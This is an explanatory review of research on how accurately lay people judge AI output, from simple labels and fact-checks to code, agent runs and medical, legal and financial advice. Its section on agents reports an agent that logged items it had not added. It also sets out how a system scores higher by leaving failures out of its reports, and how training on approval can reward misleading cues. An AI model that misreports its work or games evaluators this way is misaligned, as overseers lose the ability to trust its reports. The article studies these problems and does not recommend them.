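Computer science has a formal version of the argument. For a large class of problems called NP, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that a computer can't quickly solve all of these problems. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so we can't infer from this belief how common such problems are. Producing an answer can also be easier than checking it. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers, but a person who sees only the result may find it extremely hard to confirm that it is the product of exactly two primes. If the two primes come with the result, the check is easy. Whether an evaluator can check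 an answer therefore depends partly on the evidence that comes with it.

Leike also acknowledges exceptions, such as food supplements. Buyers can't tell whether a supplement contains what the label claims without expensive laboratory equipment, so they go by how they feel after taking it, and low-quality products often flood the market. A tenant who receives legal advice is in a similar position. Wei notes that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Someone can also propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

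One of Leike's main examples is peer review at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours by Leike's estimate, and reviewing it takes about 12, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This agreement is limited evidence that they judged well, because they could have agreed on the wrong papers. If each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still have agreed 62.5% of the time. The reviewers were also experts, so their success is little evidence that lay evaluators could do the same.

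Confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out is much easier than confirming that an answer has no important flaws, which is what an evaluator in effect vouches for by approving it. A lay reader can often see that two clauses in a contract contradict each other once someone points to them. To confirm that the contract contains no trap, the reader would have to go through every clause and know how each could cause trouble. Similarly, the lay person who tests Wei's website can see that photos load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely. Leike adds that checking becomes harder still if a system hides flaws deliberately, or if evaluators can't run a program because it might do damage. In that case, rewriting the program from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

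Wei also proposes, as a "verifier's law", that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training goes best when people agree on what a good solution is and a computer can check many solutions quickly. If this is right, developers will increasingly need lay evaluators only for the tasks that are hardest to check.

### Nine tasks compared

Tasks can be hard to judge for quite different reasons. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares dividing tasks into "easy to verify" and "hard to verify" to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. The table below therefore treats four features separately. Its entries are estimates based on the theory, not measurements, and assume an evaluator with no training in the subject.

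| What the evaluator must judge | Feedback | Valid cues a lay person can use | Decomposability | Cost of checking | Expected lay verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a paragraph is fluent | Plenty, from everyday reading and conversation | Strong | High, but rarely needed | Seconds | Reliable |
| Whether a photo shows a dog | Plenty, from childhood | Strong | Low, but not needed | Seconds | Reliable |
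| Whether an answer follows a stated format, such as five points of under 20 words | Immediate, if the evaluator counts | Strong | High | A minute | Reliable, if the evaluator counts |
| Whether a source supports a stated fact | Immediate, if the evaluator reads the source | Weak in the answer, strong in the source | High | Minutes | Reliable, if the evaluator reads the source |
| Whether a long program is correct | Fast for visible faults, slow for hidden ones | Weak in the code | Moderate | Low to run it, high to find hidden faults | Mixed |
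| Whether a diagnosis is right | Late or never | Weak | Moderate | High, since it needs a clinician and perhaps tests | Poor |
| Whether a contract clause protects the tenant | Only if there is a dispute | Weak | Moderate | High, since it needs a lawyer | Poor |
| Whether a ten-year forecast is right | After ten years | Almost none, even for experts | High | Impossible for now | Poor |
| Whether they enjoyed a story | Immediate, from their own reaction | Their reaction is the standard | Low, but not needed | None | Valid for that person |

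Lay verdicts on diagnoses, contract clauses and ten-year forecasts all rate poorly in the table. Replacing lay evaluators with experts should help with the first two, because doctors and lawyers can use cues that lay people miss, but it should do little for the forecasts.

Decomposability does not make the forecast easier to judge either. A ten-year forecast about a country's economy divides neatly into forecasts about its population, trade and energy prices, but each of those is also hard to judge. Decomposition is more promising for a page of factual claims. Microsoft's *Claimify*, for example, breaks a long AI-written text into simple factual statements for checking. Advice and interpretation are not always as easy to break down.

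Preparation can also make output easier to check. Wei points out that an answer key makes it trivial to check the final answer to a competition maths problem, and that a good set of tests does much the same for a program. Someone with expertise has to prepare the key or the tests, but many lay evaluators can then use them.

### Six predictions

The theory leads to six predictions about lay evaluators, and experiments could show each of them to be wrong.

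1. Lay evaluators will be accurate where a check is cheap, and less accurate as it takes more time, money or knowledge. Because people skip even easy checks, they will make some mistakes at the cheap end too. If lay evaluators were about equally accurate whatever a check cost, on questions of similar difficulty, this prediction would be wrong.

2. When the results of advice come late or never, as with much medical and legal advice, approval will depend more on an answer's manner than on its correctness. Researchers could test this by giving right and wrong answers the same length and tone. The prediction fails if lay evaluators still choose the right answers by a wide margin, or if making an answer sound more confident does not make them more likely to approve it.

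3. Where taste is the standard, people's feedback will be valid for their own taste but unstable on questions they have not thought about. Someone who reads a thriller every week should give much the same verdict on a thriller next month. Someone who considers for the first time how a chatbot should talk about grief may give a different answer when the wording of the question changes. Equally steady answers to familiar and unfamiliar questions would count against this prediction, as would unsteady answers to both.

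4. Larger crowds will remove random error but not shared error. This is partly a matter of arithmetic. The part that could be false is the assumption that lay evaluators share enough errors for it to matter. If the majority verdicts of large lay crowds nearly always matched the gold labels on professional questions, their errors must have been mostly random.

5. Training on approval will make once-valid cues misleading. Suppose that answers with citations are more accurate at first and that evaluators reward them. Training will then favour citations in wrong answers as well as right ones. Reward models could make this worse, since those in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* favoured jargon and vague statements more often than people did. The prediction is wrong if cues such as citations and a confident tone remain as closely tied to correctness after training as they were before.

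6. Giving evaluators outcome feedback, or splitting a judgement into smaller ones, will make them more accurate. In a later experiment by Shaw and Nave, some participants learned immediately whether each answer was right and earned money for correct ones. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers when they consulted it, compared with 20.0% in the group without feedback or payments. The experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of money. Feedback can also fail, as the course chapter *Expertise* shows with a 1991 experiment on 72 business students. They made 20 offers for a company of unknown value and saw the result each time, but only five learned that the best offer was nothing. This prediction would be wrong if neither change improved accuracy even on tasks with valid cues and parts that lay people can check.

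## How accurate are lay evaluators when the answer can be checked?

If the first prediction is right, lay evaluators should be most accurate on simple labels, which are easy to check, less accurate on factual claims, and least accurate on programs, the work of AI agents and specialist science. Researchers have tested people on all of these, but seldom with the same kind of evaluator or the same measure of success.

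An evaluator who approves a wrong answer may have had no way to check it, or may have skipped a check they could have made. Developers need to know which, because better pay or more time might help, but only if the evaluator could have checked.

### Simple labels

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for small payments. They used five language tasks for which expert labels already existed and collected ten worker labels for every item. In one task, workers read a paragraph containing the word "president" and said whether it meant the head of an organisation such as a company, the head of a foreign country or the head of the United States. The majority matched the expert label on 99.4% of 177 examples. The one mismatch was an error in the expert label, which listed an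 Egyptian president who planned to visit Libya as the head of a company. Nine of the ten workers had chosen a different label.

A majority vote of ten amateurs correctly identified which of two events came first in 94% of 462 pairs. When they judged whether one sentence follows from another (as "Oil prices drop" follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump"), the majority matched the gold label 89.7% of the time. This was close to expert level, since experts had agreed with one another on 91% to 96% of such pairs. The whole set of 21,690 labels cost $25.82.

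Single workers did worse than groups. When workers rated headlines for emotions such as fear and joy, one worker's ratings correlated with an expert panel's at 0.43 on average, compared with 0.58 for another expert's. On average, it took four workers to match one expert. The researchers had also picked tasks that they thought would come naturally to people without training, and English speakers already had years of practice with words like "president".

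Crowdworkers have done worse in more recent comparisons. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) used 14 labelling tasks from published political science, such as deciding whether a text is about taxes. The three authors, all PhD students, and 13 language models labelled 100 texts for each task. The authors also recruited 165 crowdworkers, who each labelled 20 texts using the same written instructions. The crowdworkers agreed with the authors much less than recent language models did. But half of the crowdworkers' texts were those the models had disagreed on most, so they included more hard cases than a random sample would.

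Some of these tasks may not have had a clear right answer. Pairs of authors agreed on 98.7% of texts when looking for negative campaigning, but on only 53.3% when looking for emotive rhetoric, which is little better than tossing coins. When they rewrote vague instructions for another task and labelled the texts again, their agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Some apparent evaluator errors may therefore come from poorly written instructions.

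*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) gives an even lower figure for Mechanical Turk workers, whose agreement with one another was 0.07 on a similar scale. GPT-4 and another language model scored above 0.70, and experts reached 0.85 after reconciling their differences. Agreement is only a rough guide to accuracy. On a yes-or-no task with equal numbers of each answer, two people who make independent mistakes would score 0.07 if each were right about 63% of the time.

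These tasks mostly require careful reading, so lack of ability seems unlikely to explain such poor results. Nakamura and colleagues expected crowdworkers to do worse because they have less reason to pay attention. That is plausible, but the researchers did not vary pay or effort to test it.

### Factual claims

An evaluator usually has to look beyond the answer to check a fact. The Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) asked 475 people to check 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot Gemini had written for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The participants came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid research. They could search the web, and the researchers asked them to put quality before speed. The gold label was the majority verdict of three people with training in fact-checking.

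Individual verdicts were right 75.1% of the time. On average, five or six people judged each sentence, and their majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time, though the paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the same round. An AI rater that could search the web scored 87.7%.

The 50% expected from random guessing is probably too low a baseline. The sentences were a realistic sample of Gemini's output, and if most of them were true, someone who approved every sentence unread would also have scored well above 50%. However, the researchers counted "can't confidently assess" as wrong, so some of the errors were admissions of doubt rather than mistaken approvals.

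People were more accurate than the AI rater on the sentences it was unsure about. The researchers ran the AI up to 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that reached the same verdict. On the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. These sentences were chosen because the AI was unsure about them, so it was bound to do badly. Human accuracy fell much less, which suggests that people and the AI find different sentences difficult. Using human verdicts for these 280 sentences and AI verdicts for the rest raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

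Participants completed about 25 ratings an hour, so they may have been rushing. To test whether money would help, Jain and colleagues offered a separate group a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. The offer made people slower, but on the sentences that the AI found hard, they were right 68.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% for people without the offer, a difference that could easily be chance. Some may have doubted that they could reach 80%, so this is only moderate evidence that lack of effort was not the problem.

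Practice seems to have helped more. In a later round with participants from the same pool, individual verdicts on the full set were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. Weaker participants may have dropped out, but if they did not, many of the earlier mistakes probably came from people who had not yet learned how to check a claim. All these figures are for people working alone. An AI assistant improved some groups' verdicts and misled others.

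#### Errors in whole answers

Jain and colleagues' participants knew exactly which sentence to check. An evaluator reading a whole answer must first decide which claims might be wrong, and crowdworkers seem to find this much harder. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to look for seven kinds of error in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. Hidden instructions made some of the models' outputs sound cautious and others authoritative. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of about 60 outputs in each style themselves.

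| Style of output | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by the authors |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3% of outputs | 20.3% of outputs |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers caught at most about a fifth of the factual errors in the ordinary outputs and less than a tenth in the authoritative ones, even if all their marks were correct. The researchers used the most common verdict on each output, which may have excluded some errors that only one person noticed. The difference between crowdworkers and authors is still too large to be explained by the small sample. The effect of tone is less certain because a difference of a few percentage points represents only a handful of outputs. But across all the styles, crowdworkers also marked fewer errors in outputs that other people had rated as more assertive.

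The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but probably did little searching. They earned 60p for each pair of outputs, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes answering seven questions about each of the two outputs. They also missed errors they could have found by comparing the output with the prompt, which was on the page in front of them. The authors found that 15.2% of ordinary outputs misrepresented information in the prompt, such as the news article being summarised, but the crowdworkers marked only 5.0% as doing so.

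Some crowdworkers seem to have judged factual accuracy by their overall impression of an answer. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues showed people answers written for a different prompt. People rightly marked these as irrelevant but also as less factual, even though a correct recipe for sloe gin, for example, is still correct under an unrelated question.

More recent work also suggests that crowdworkers struggle with whole texts. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) hired Prolific workers who had passed a qualifying test to highlight errors in short AI-written weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. The workers could check each text against the underlying data and spent about two minutes on it. The researchers reviewed 108 of the highlights and judged 49 fully correct. Another 17 were labelled with the wrong type of error,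 and 31 were incorrect. These workers raised false alarms, whereas Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers mostly missed errors.

Neither Kasner and colleagues nor Jain and colleagues varied the tone of what people read. Their results support the finding that lay evaluators misjudge facts, but they don't show whether an assertive tone makes this worse.

### Programs

Some faults in a program are harder to find than others because they appear only in certain cases, which someone has to think of. For example, a program that averages exam marks might work unless a student was absent.

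In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with varying programming experience work on Python tasks with an AI coding agent, a system that writes and edits code by itself. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that made an automatic check fail, and sometimes had a fault that the checks missed. Participants readily noticed that the code was faulty when a check failed, but when faulty code passed the checks, they often missed the fault and felt highly confident in their verdict.

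Some of these participants made only generic checks, and others never ran a test that could have exposed the fault. Still others checked the code and saw evidence of the fault but misunderstood it. It is harder to tell whether the first two groups were unable to test for the fault or just didn't. They could all run the code, but a person who has no idea what might be wrong doesn't know what to test.

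The same researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they accepted work unchecked when they were short of time, when the task did not matter much, or when the AI had been right before. One said that skipping checks was "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness, while another admitted that, when busy, they did not always notice they were doing it. A third started checking again after an AI system cited an article that did not exist. Skipping a check can be sensible when an error would do little harm, but a run of good results may make people less likely to catch the next error.

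People also like some programming answers that contain errors. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and others in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues thought ChatGPT's chattier style explained much of its appeal, but participants still preferred the human answers more often, so they were not choosing on that style alone.

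### Long tasks that an agent reports on

Agents now do many kinds of work besides programming. Someone may ask an agent to compare insurance policies and return an hour later to a finished table. The agent may have visited dozens of web pages, but the person usually sees only the table and perhaps a log of the agent's actions.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. The participants already knew about such agents and could correct this one or take over at any time. The final result was still wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to add a pizza to an online basket, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

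In the failed pizza order, the agent logged that it had added three items to the basket, but the basket held only two. The participant read the log and believed it without looking at the basket, where the mistake was easy to see.

The appetisers were harder to check because the task was to find all of them, and a list with three recipes missing looks just like a complete one. In most of the failed attempts, the agent had not scrolled down to the section where the appetisers were listed. To notice this, the participant would have had to search the website themselves, which was the job they had given to the agent.

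Omissions are hard to catch even in a short text. Kasner and colleagues point out that their method, in which evaluators highlight the faulty words, is poorly suited to omissions. If a contract summary leaves out a penalty clause, for example, the evaluator has no words to highlight.

#### Partial observation

Researchers call this problem partial observation, because the evaluator sees only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies it mathematically. In a simple version of the idea, $s$ is what the agent actually did and $o$ is what the evaluator sees. The evaluator can't score $s$ directly, so the score depends on what they think probably happened:

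$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_s P(s \mid o)\,V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the value of each possible outcome, and $P(s \mid o)$ is how likely the evaluator thinks that outcome is after seeing $o$. Suppose an agent files only 48 of 50 invoices, and the company values full success at 1 and this result at 0.8. If the agent reports the two failures, the evaluator gives it 0.8. If it writes only "invoices filed", the evaluator might think there is a 90% chance that it filed all 50 and a 10% chance that it filed 48. The score is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98, so the agent scores higher for the same work by leaving out the failures.

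The evaluator's estimate of 90% may be right for reports of this kind. But if two pieces of work produce the same report, even a careful evaluator will give them the same score. The evaluator needs more evidence, such as the list of filed invoices, to tell them apart.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that when evaluators see only part of a system's work, RLHF can reward the system for making that work look better than it is. The proofs assume that what the evaluator sees depends on the state of the world and not directly on the system's actions, so they don't cover a system that lies, such as an investment manager that tells clients their savings are growing when they are not. Many agents write their own reports, so evaluators may face a harder problem than the one in the proofs.

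#### When evaluators see the whole record

Evaluators can give more consistent verdicts when they have the full record and know what to look for. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students in AI judged whether agents had completed tasks that involved several computer applications. The students had the instructions, a checklist, every action and the screenshots. Two students judging independently agreed on 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, and the students were closer to experts than to lay evaluators, so the figures are best read as an upper limit on what lay people might achieve.

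Finding where a long task went wrong is harder. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 graduate students in computer science looked for the step that had caused each failure. Pairs of students chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. The students already knew that the task had failed, which users often don't know.

Reading a full record also takes time. Reviewers of agent runs in *Counsel* (2026), who could see an AI judge's comments, spent about 20 minutes on each run in one set and 30 minutes in another that involved code. An evaluator working at the speed of Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers could read little more than an agent's final message.

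Human evaluators may approve too many agent runs even when the check is easy. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 runs that people had labelled successful in a public dataset, and judged that 8 had failed. In one, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a mobile screenshot. Seeing the difference takes no special knowledge. This is a small sample and one expert's opinion, but a false approval rate of about 27% is high for labels that developers might use to test other systems.

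### Specialist science questions

Some answers are hard to check even for people with plenty of time and web access. The best-known evidence comes from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that people could not find the answers with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside the relevant field got 34% right, spending over 30 minutes on average on each question with unrestricted web access. Each question has four options, so guessing would get 25%. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions they later identified as flawed.

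The outsiders' 34% is the score we would expect if they knew 12% of the answers and guessed the rest. By the same calculation, the specialists' 65% corresponds to knowing 53% of the answers. The outsiders were capable and made a serious effort, so their low score is strong evidence that they could not check the answers. Paying them to spend a few more minutes would probably have made little difference.

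The writers deliberately made these questions hard to look up, so the 12% figure doesn't apply to science questions in general. Outsiders' scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that developers often use to test AI systems, are an even less fair measure of what lay people can check, because the subset includes only questions that both specialists answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong.

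The participants also chose among options without explanations, while someone judging an AI answer usually sees an explanation, which could help or mislead them.

AI systems now do better on these questions than the specialists did. According to *GPQA*, a page of test results from UK Government BEIS, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had answered 92.9% of the Diamond questions correctly by December 2025, compared with 69.7% for the specialists. Hiring specialists to judge the answers would therefore help less than it once did, at least when they work alone on questions like these.

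### Does accuracy fall as checks get harder?

The table below is ordered roughly from the checks that take the least effort to those that take the most. It includes only studies that reported how often evaluators were right or how many errors they caught or missed.

| Task | Evaluator | What a check takes | Chance level | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the meaning of "president" | Majority of ten crowdworkers | Reading a paragraph | 33% | 99.4% |
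| Say which of two events came first | Majority of ten crowdworkers | Reading a passage | 50% | 94% |
| Say whether one sentence follows from another | Majority of ten crowdworkers | Reading two sentences | 50% | 89.7% |
| Say whether a sentence is true | One crowdworker with web access | A few minutes of searching | 50% | 75.1% |
| Find factual errors in a whole answer | Crowdworkers with web access | Searching for each claim | Not comparable | Marked 4.3% of answers, while the authors marked 20.3% |
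| Say whether an agent succeeded | Human annotators | Following the agent's actions | Not comparable | 22 of 30 approvals were right |
| Answer a specialist science question | One skilled non-expert with web access | Over 30 minutes, often without success | 25% | 34% |

The results broadly follow the predicted order, from near-perfect scores on simple labels to scores close to guessing on specialist science. But the top three results come from groups of ten, and majorities also did better than individuals at fact-checking. Comparing those groups with individual fact-checkers therefore exaggerates the drop in accuracy. Researchers also chose the simple tasks because they suited lay people and wrote the science questions so that outsiders would fail them, which explains some of the order.

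A fair test would vary how much effort a check takes while keeping the task equally difficult. Dissanayake and colleagues came closest to this. Their participants reviewed the same kind of code from the same agent, and did far better when an automatic check failed than when they had to find the fault themselves. This supports the prediction that easier checking improves accuracy, although the failed check also warned participants that something was wrong.

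That warning may matter as much as the effort a check takes. Crowdworkers missed contradictions between an answer and the prompt beside it, a user believed a log without looking at the basket, and annotators approved a run that had opened the wrong kind of screenshot. All three checks would have taken little effort, but nothing prompted anyone to make them. Lay evaluators are probably reliable only when a check takes little effort and they have a reason to think the answer might be wrong.

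## How well do they judge medical, legal and other professional advice?

People who can't check advice beforehand can sometimes follow it and see what happens, as with a new recipe. Much professional advice can't be checked this way either. The second prediction is that people will judge such advice more by how it is presented than by whether it is correct.

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a search good before they buy it, as with the size of a sofa, and an experience good once they use it, as with a restaurant meal. They may never be able to judge a credence good, so they have to take its quality on trust. A driver whose car runs well after a garage has replaced a part still doesn't know whether the old part was faulty. Valsecchi (2018) writes in *Learning from Experts* that the supplier of a credence good knows more than the consumer about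 what the consumer needed, even after providing the service. One of the main problems in these markets is that experts sell people more treatment than they need.

### Why results seldom settle the question

Suppose a chatbot tells someone with a sore throat that they probably have a bacterial infection and should ask for antibiotics. They take the antibiotics and feel better within a week. Most sore throats clear up in about a week anyway, so the recovery is weak evidence that the diagnosis was right. To know whether the advice helped, the patient would need to know how they would have done without the antibiotics. Other medical advice, such as advice to ignore a mole, takes years to prove right or wrong.

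A contract clause may never be tested. If a tenant signs a lease with an unfair clause about cleaning costs and the landlord never uses it, the tenant won't learn that the advice to sign was bad. If there is a dispute, the result will also depend on the evidence, the judge and how far the landlord is willing to pursue it.

Neither doctors nor lay people can see what would have happened to a particular patient without treatment, but doctors can draw on trials that compared many treated and untreated people. Lay people usually lack this knowledge. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, points out that they also have no training in interpreting symptoms, comparing possible diagnoses, or judging whether an AI system's output is reliable in their own case.

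Some professional advice is much easier to judge. People can tell within minutes whether advice on stopping a nosebleed worked, and anyone can look up the deadline for appealing a parking fine. The second prediction therefore applies to some parts of an answer more than others.

### Medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues came closest to testing the prediction directly in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024). They collected 150 patient questions that doctors had answered on the website HealthTap, and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too. Four physicians graded the AI answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high in accuracy and 44% as low. In one experiment, 96 lay people imagined that they were the patient and each read ten questions, with one answer to each, without knowing who had written the answers.

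| Answer | Easy to understand (1–5) | Judged valid | Trustworthy (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 4.58 | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 4.48 | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 3.97 | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants judged 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid. They did somewhat better than chance at telling accurate AI answers from inaccurate ones, but the difference was 8 percentage points, far from the wide margin that would refute the prediction. The three kinds of answer did not differ significantly in length, emotional tone or reading ease by a standard formula, so these features probably don't explain the ratings. But the three kinds rank in the same order in every column, so the answers that people found easiest to understand also scored highest for validity and trust, as we would expect if people judged correctness partly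 by clarity. Some of the doctors' answers read like hurried notes, and one began "2 difficulties with: this question."

The gold labels in this experiment are open to doubt. An answer counted as low in accuracy if most of the physicians answered "maybe" or "no" when asked whether it was accurate, so some of these answers may have been only partly wrong. The physicians also knew that AI had written them. When three of the four also graded the HealthTap doctors' answers, they rated the AI answers as significantly less accurate, but six other physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference. Some of the lay judgments scored as mistakes may therefore have been correct.

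In another experiment, Shekar and colleagues randomly labeled the answers shown to 100 people as coming from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. The labels mostly made little difference. The "doctor" label raised trust in the high-accuracy AI answers but had no clear effect on the low-accuracy ones.

More recent AI systems make fewer medical mistakes, so there is less for lay people to miss. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer 30 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five physicians and ten lay people rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. The physicians flagged invented facts in less than 1% of their ratings, but they still rated GPT-5's answers the most accurate, the most complete and the least likely to cause harm. The lay people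 gave all three models similarly high marks.

Lay raters' difficulty telling better answers from worse ones did little harm here because most of the answers were good, but it would matter more if developers trained a reward model on such ratings. The GPT-5 answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand, so rewarding ease of reading could work against accuracy. Lay people tended to trust Gemini's more accurate answers more. Neither pattern is certain, because the study had only 30 answers per model and ten lay raters.

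#### When patients trust AI less

Lay people don't always overtrust AI advice. *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 4,257 real consultations between cancer patients and oncologists in China. GPT-4 answered the same messages, and a panel of 20 other cancer patients rated both sets of replies. The researchers did not tell the panel the source of each reply and removed GPT-4's disclaimers and its suggestions to see a professional.

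The patients trusted both sources equally when the messages asked about symptoms or test results, rating about 78% of replies from each as at least moderately trustworthy. When the messages asked for a treatment decision, they gave this rating to 93.3% of the oncologists' replies but only 50.7% of the chatbot's. Three oncologists who reviewed these treatment replies judged 98.0% of the human replies and 96.9% of the chatbot's to be fully accurate.

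Trust therefore differed by about 43 percentage points, while accuracy differed by only about 1 point. This is the opposite of over-trust, but it still fits the prediction, because something other than accuracy explained most of the difference in trust. One possible explanation is empathy, for which patients gave the oncologists a median of 4 out of 5 and the chatbot a 2 on the treatment questions.

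### Legal advice

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) compared legal advice from ChatGPT with advice from three UK lawyers. The 18 cases covered traffic, planning and property law, and participants in the UK rated how confident they would feel acting on each piece of advice, from 1 to 9. In the first experiment, 50 people who did not know the source gave ChatGPT's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. Another 50 who knew the source gave averages of 7.42 and 7.30, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, 78 people who were not told the source again rated ChatGPT's advice higher, with an average of 7.08 against 6.82 for the lawyers'.

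The preference was real but modest, and participants may have had some idea who wrote each text. In a third experiment, 110 people tried to identify the source of the texts. Given one text of each kind, they would have picked out the lawyer's about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers did not assess whether the advice was correct, so the results can't show that anyone approved bad advice. But one published example shows how little a reader has to go on. Someone building a metal fence wrote that the council had refused planning permission and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised them to comply. The lawyer said that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, and that its material and colour aren't restricted unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer was right, a homeowner who trusted ChatGPT might give up a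 fence they were entitled to build, and would probably never find out that the advice was wrong.

People preferred ChatGPT's advice even though it was shorter, averaging 124 words to the lawyers' 170, so length can't explain the preference. ChatGPT's language was harder to read by a standard formula, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also point out that lawyers tend to hedge while language models often sound overconfident, but they didn't test either explanation.

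### Financial advice

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, tested how much the style of financial advice matters by changing the style and keeping the recommendation the same. Their study used 285 US adults and eight decisions about matters such as credit card debt and emergency savings. They wrote each piece of advice in the neutral style of an AI assistant, the measured style of a financial planner and the chatty style of an online forum. Some participants saw the true source label, some a false one and others none.

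People found the planner's style clearer, better reasoned and more relevant than the AI style, by about a third of a standard deviation, and thought it less likely to mislead or harm. They also thought the source more knowledgeable when the advice was labelled as an expert's than when it had no label. These effects are moderate, and part of the preference for the planner's style may have been justified, because the planner's version spelled out trade-offs and long-term consequences, which can help someone make a decision. Kapadia and colleagues tested no wrong advice, so their experiment shows that style affects people's judgments but not whether it affects them more than correctness does.

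Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of the advice in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* Sixty people interested in investing played investors with particular needs. Each discussed four companies with an AI adviser and then ranked them as investments. A financial expert had already ranked the companies by how well they suited each investor, so the researchers could check participants' rankings against the expert's without waiting to see what happened to the share prices.

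People who used an adviser that knew nothing about the investor's needs produced rankings with a correlation of only 0.11 with the expert's. When the adviser had first interviewed the investor, the correlation was 0.31 overall and 0.48 when the interview had captured more than half of the investor's needs. Users still gave both advisers the same average score for knowledge of the stocks, 5.69 out of 7, though they did notice that the second adviser provided more of the information they needed.

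The researchers also tested two personalities for the adviser, one extroverted and one conscientious. People who used the extroverted adviser made rankings that were further from the expert's (a correlation of 0.12 compared with 0.26), but they were more willing to use it again (5.46 compared with 4.89 out of 7). Only 31 people took part in this part of the study, so the difference in the quality of the rankings may be due to chance. The adviser was also a small language model, much weaker than today's best.

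None of these medical, legal or financial experiments varied both the correctness and the manner of professional advice, so they can't show which influences people's ratings more. They do support a weaker version of the prediction, that changing the manner of advice changes ratings even when the recommendation stays the same, while large differences in quality sometimes have little effect.

### Would experts do better?

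Replacing lay evaluators with professionals helps only if the professionals can tell good advice from bad. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from four language models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes with a detailed scoring guide, then separately rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

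The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers commonly treat anything below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists' agreement ranged from 0.087 for acknowledging the limits of AI to 0.295 for active listening. They disagreed most on answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least on answers about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

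A low intraclass correlation can also mean that the answers were all about equally good, leaving few real differences to detect. That can't fully explain the low correlation here, because one psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4 for acknowledging the limits of AI and another gave 163 of those same answers a 2.

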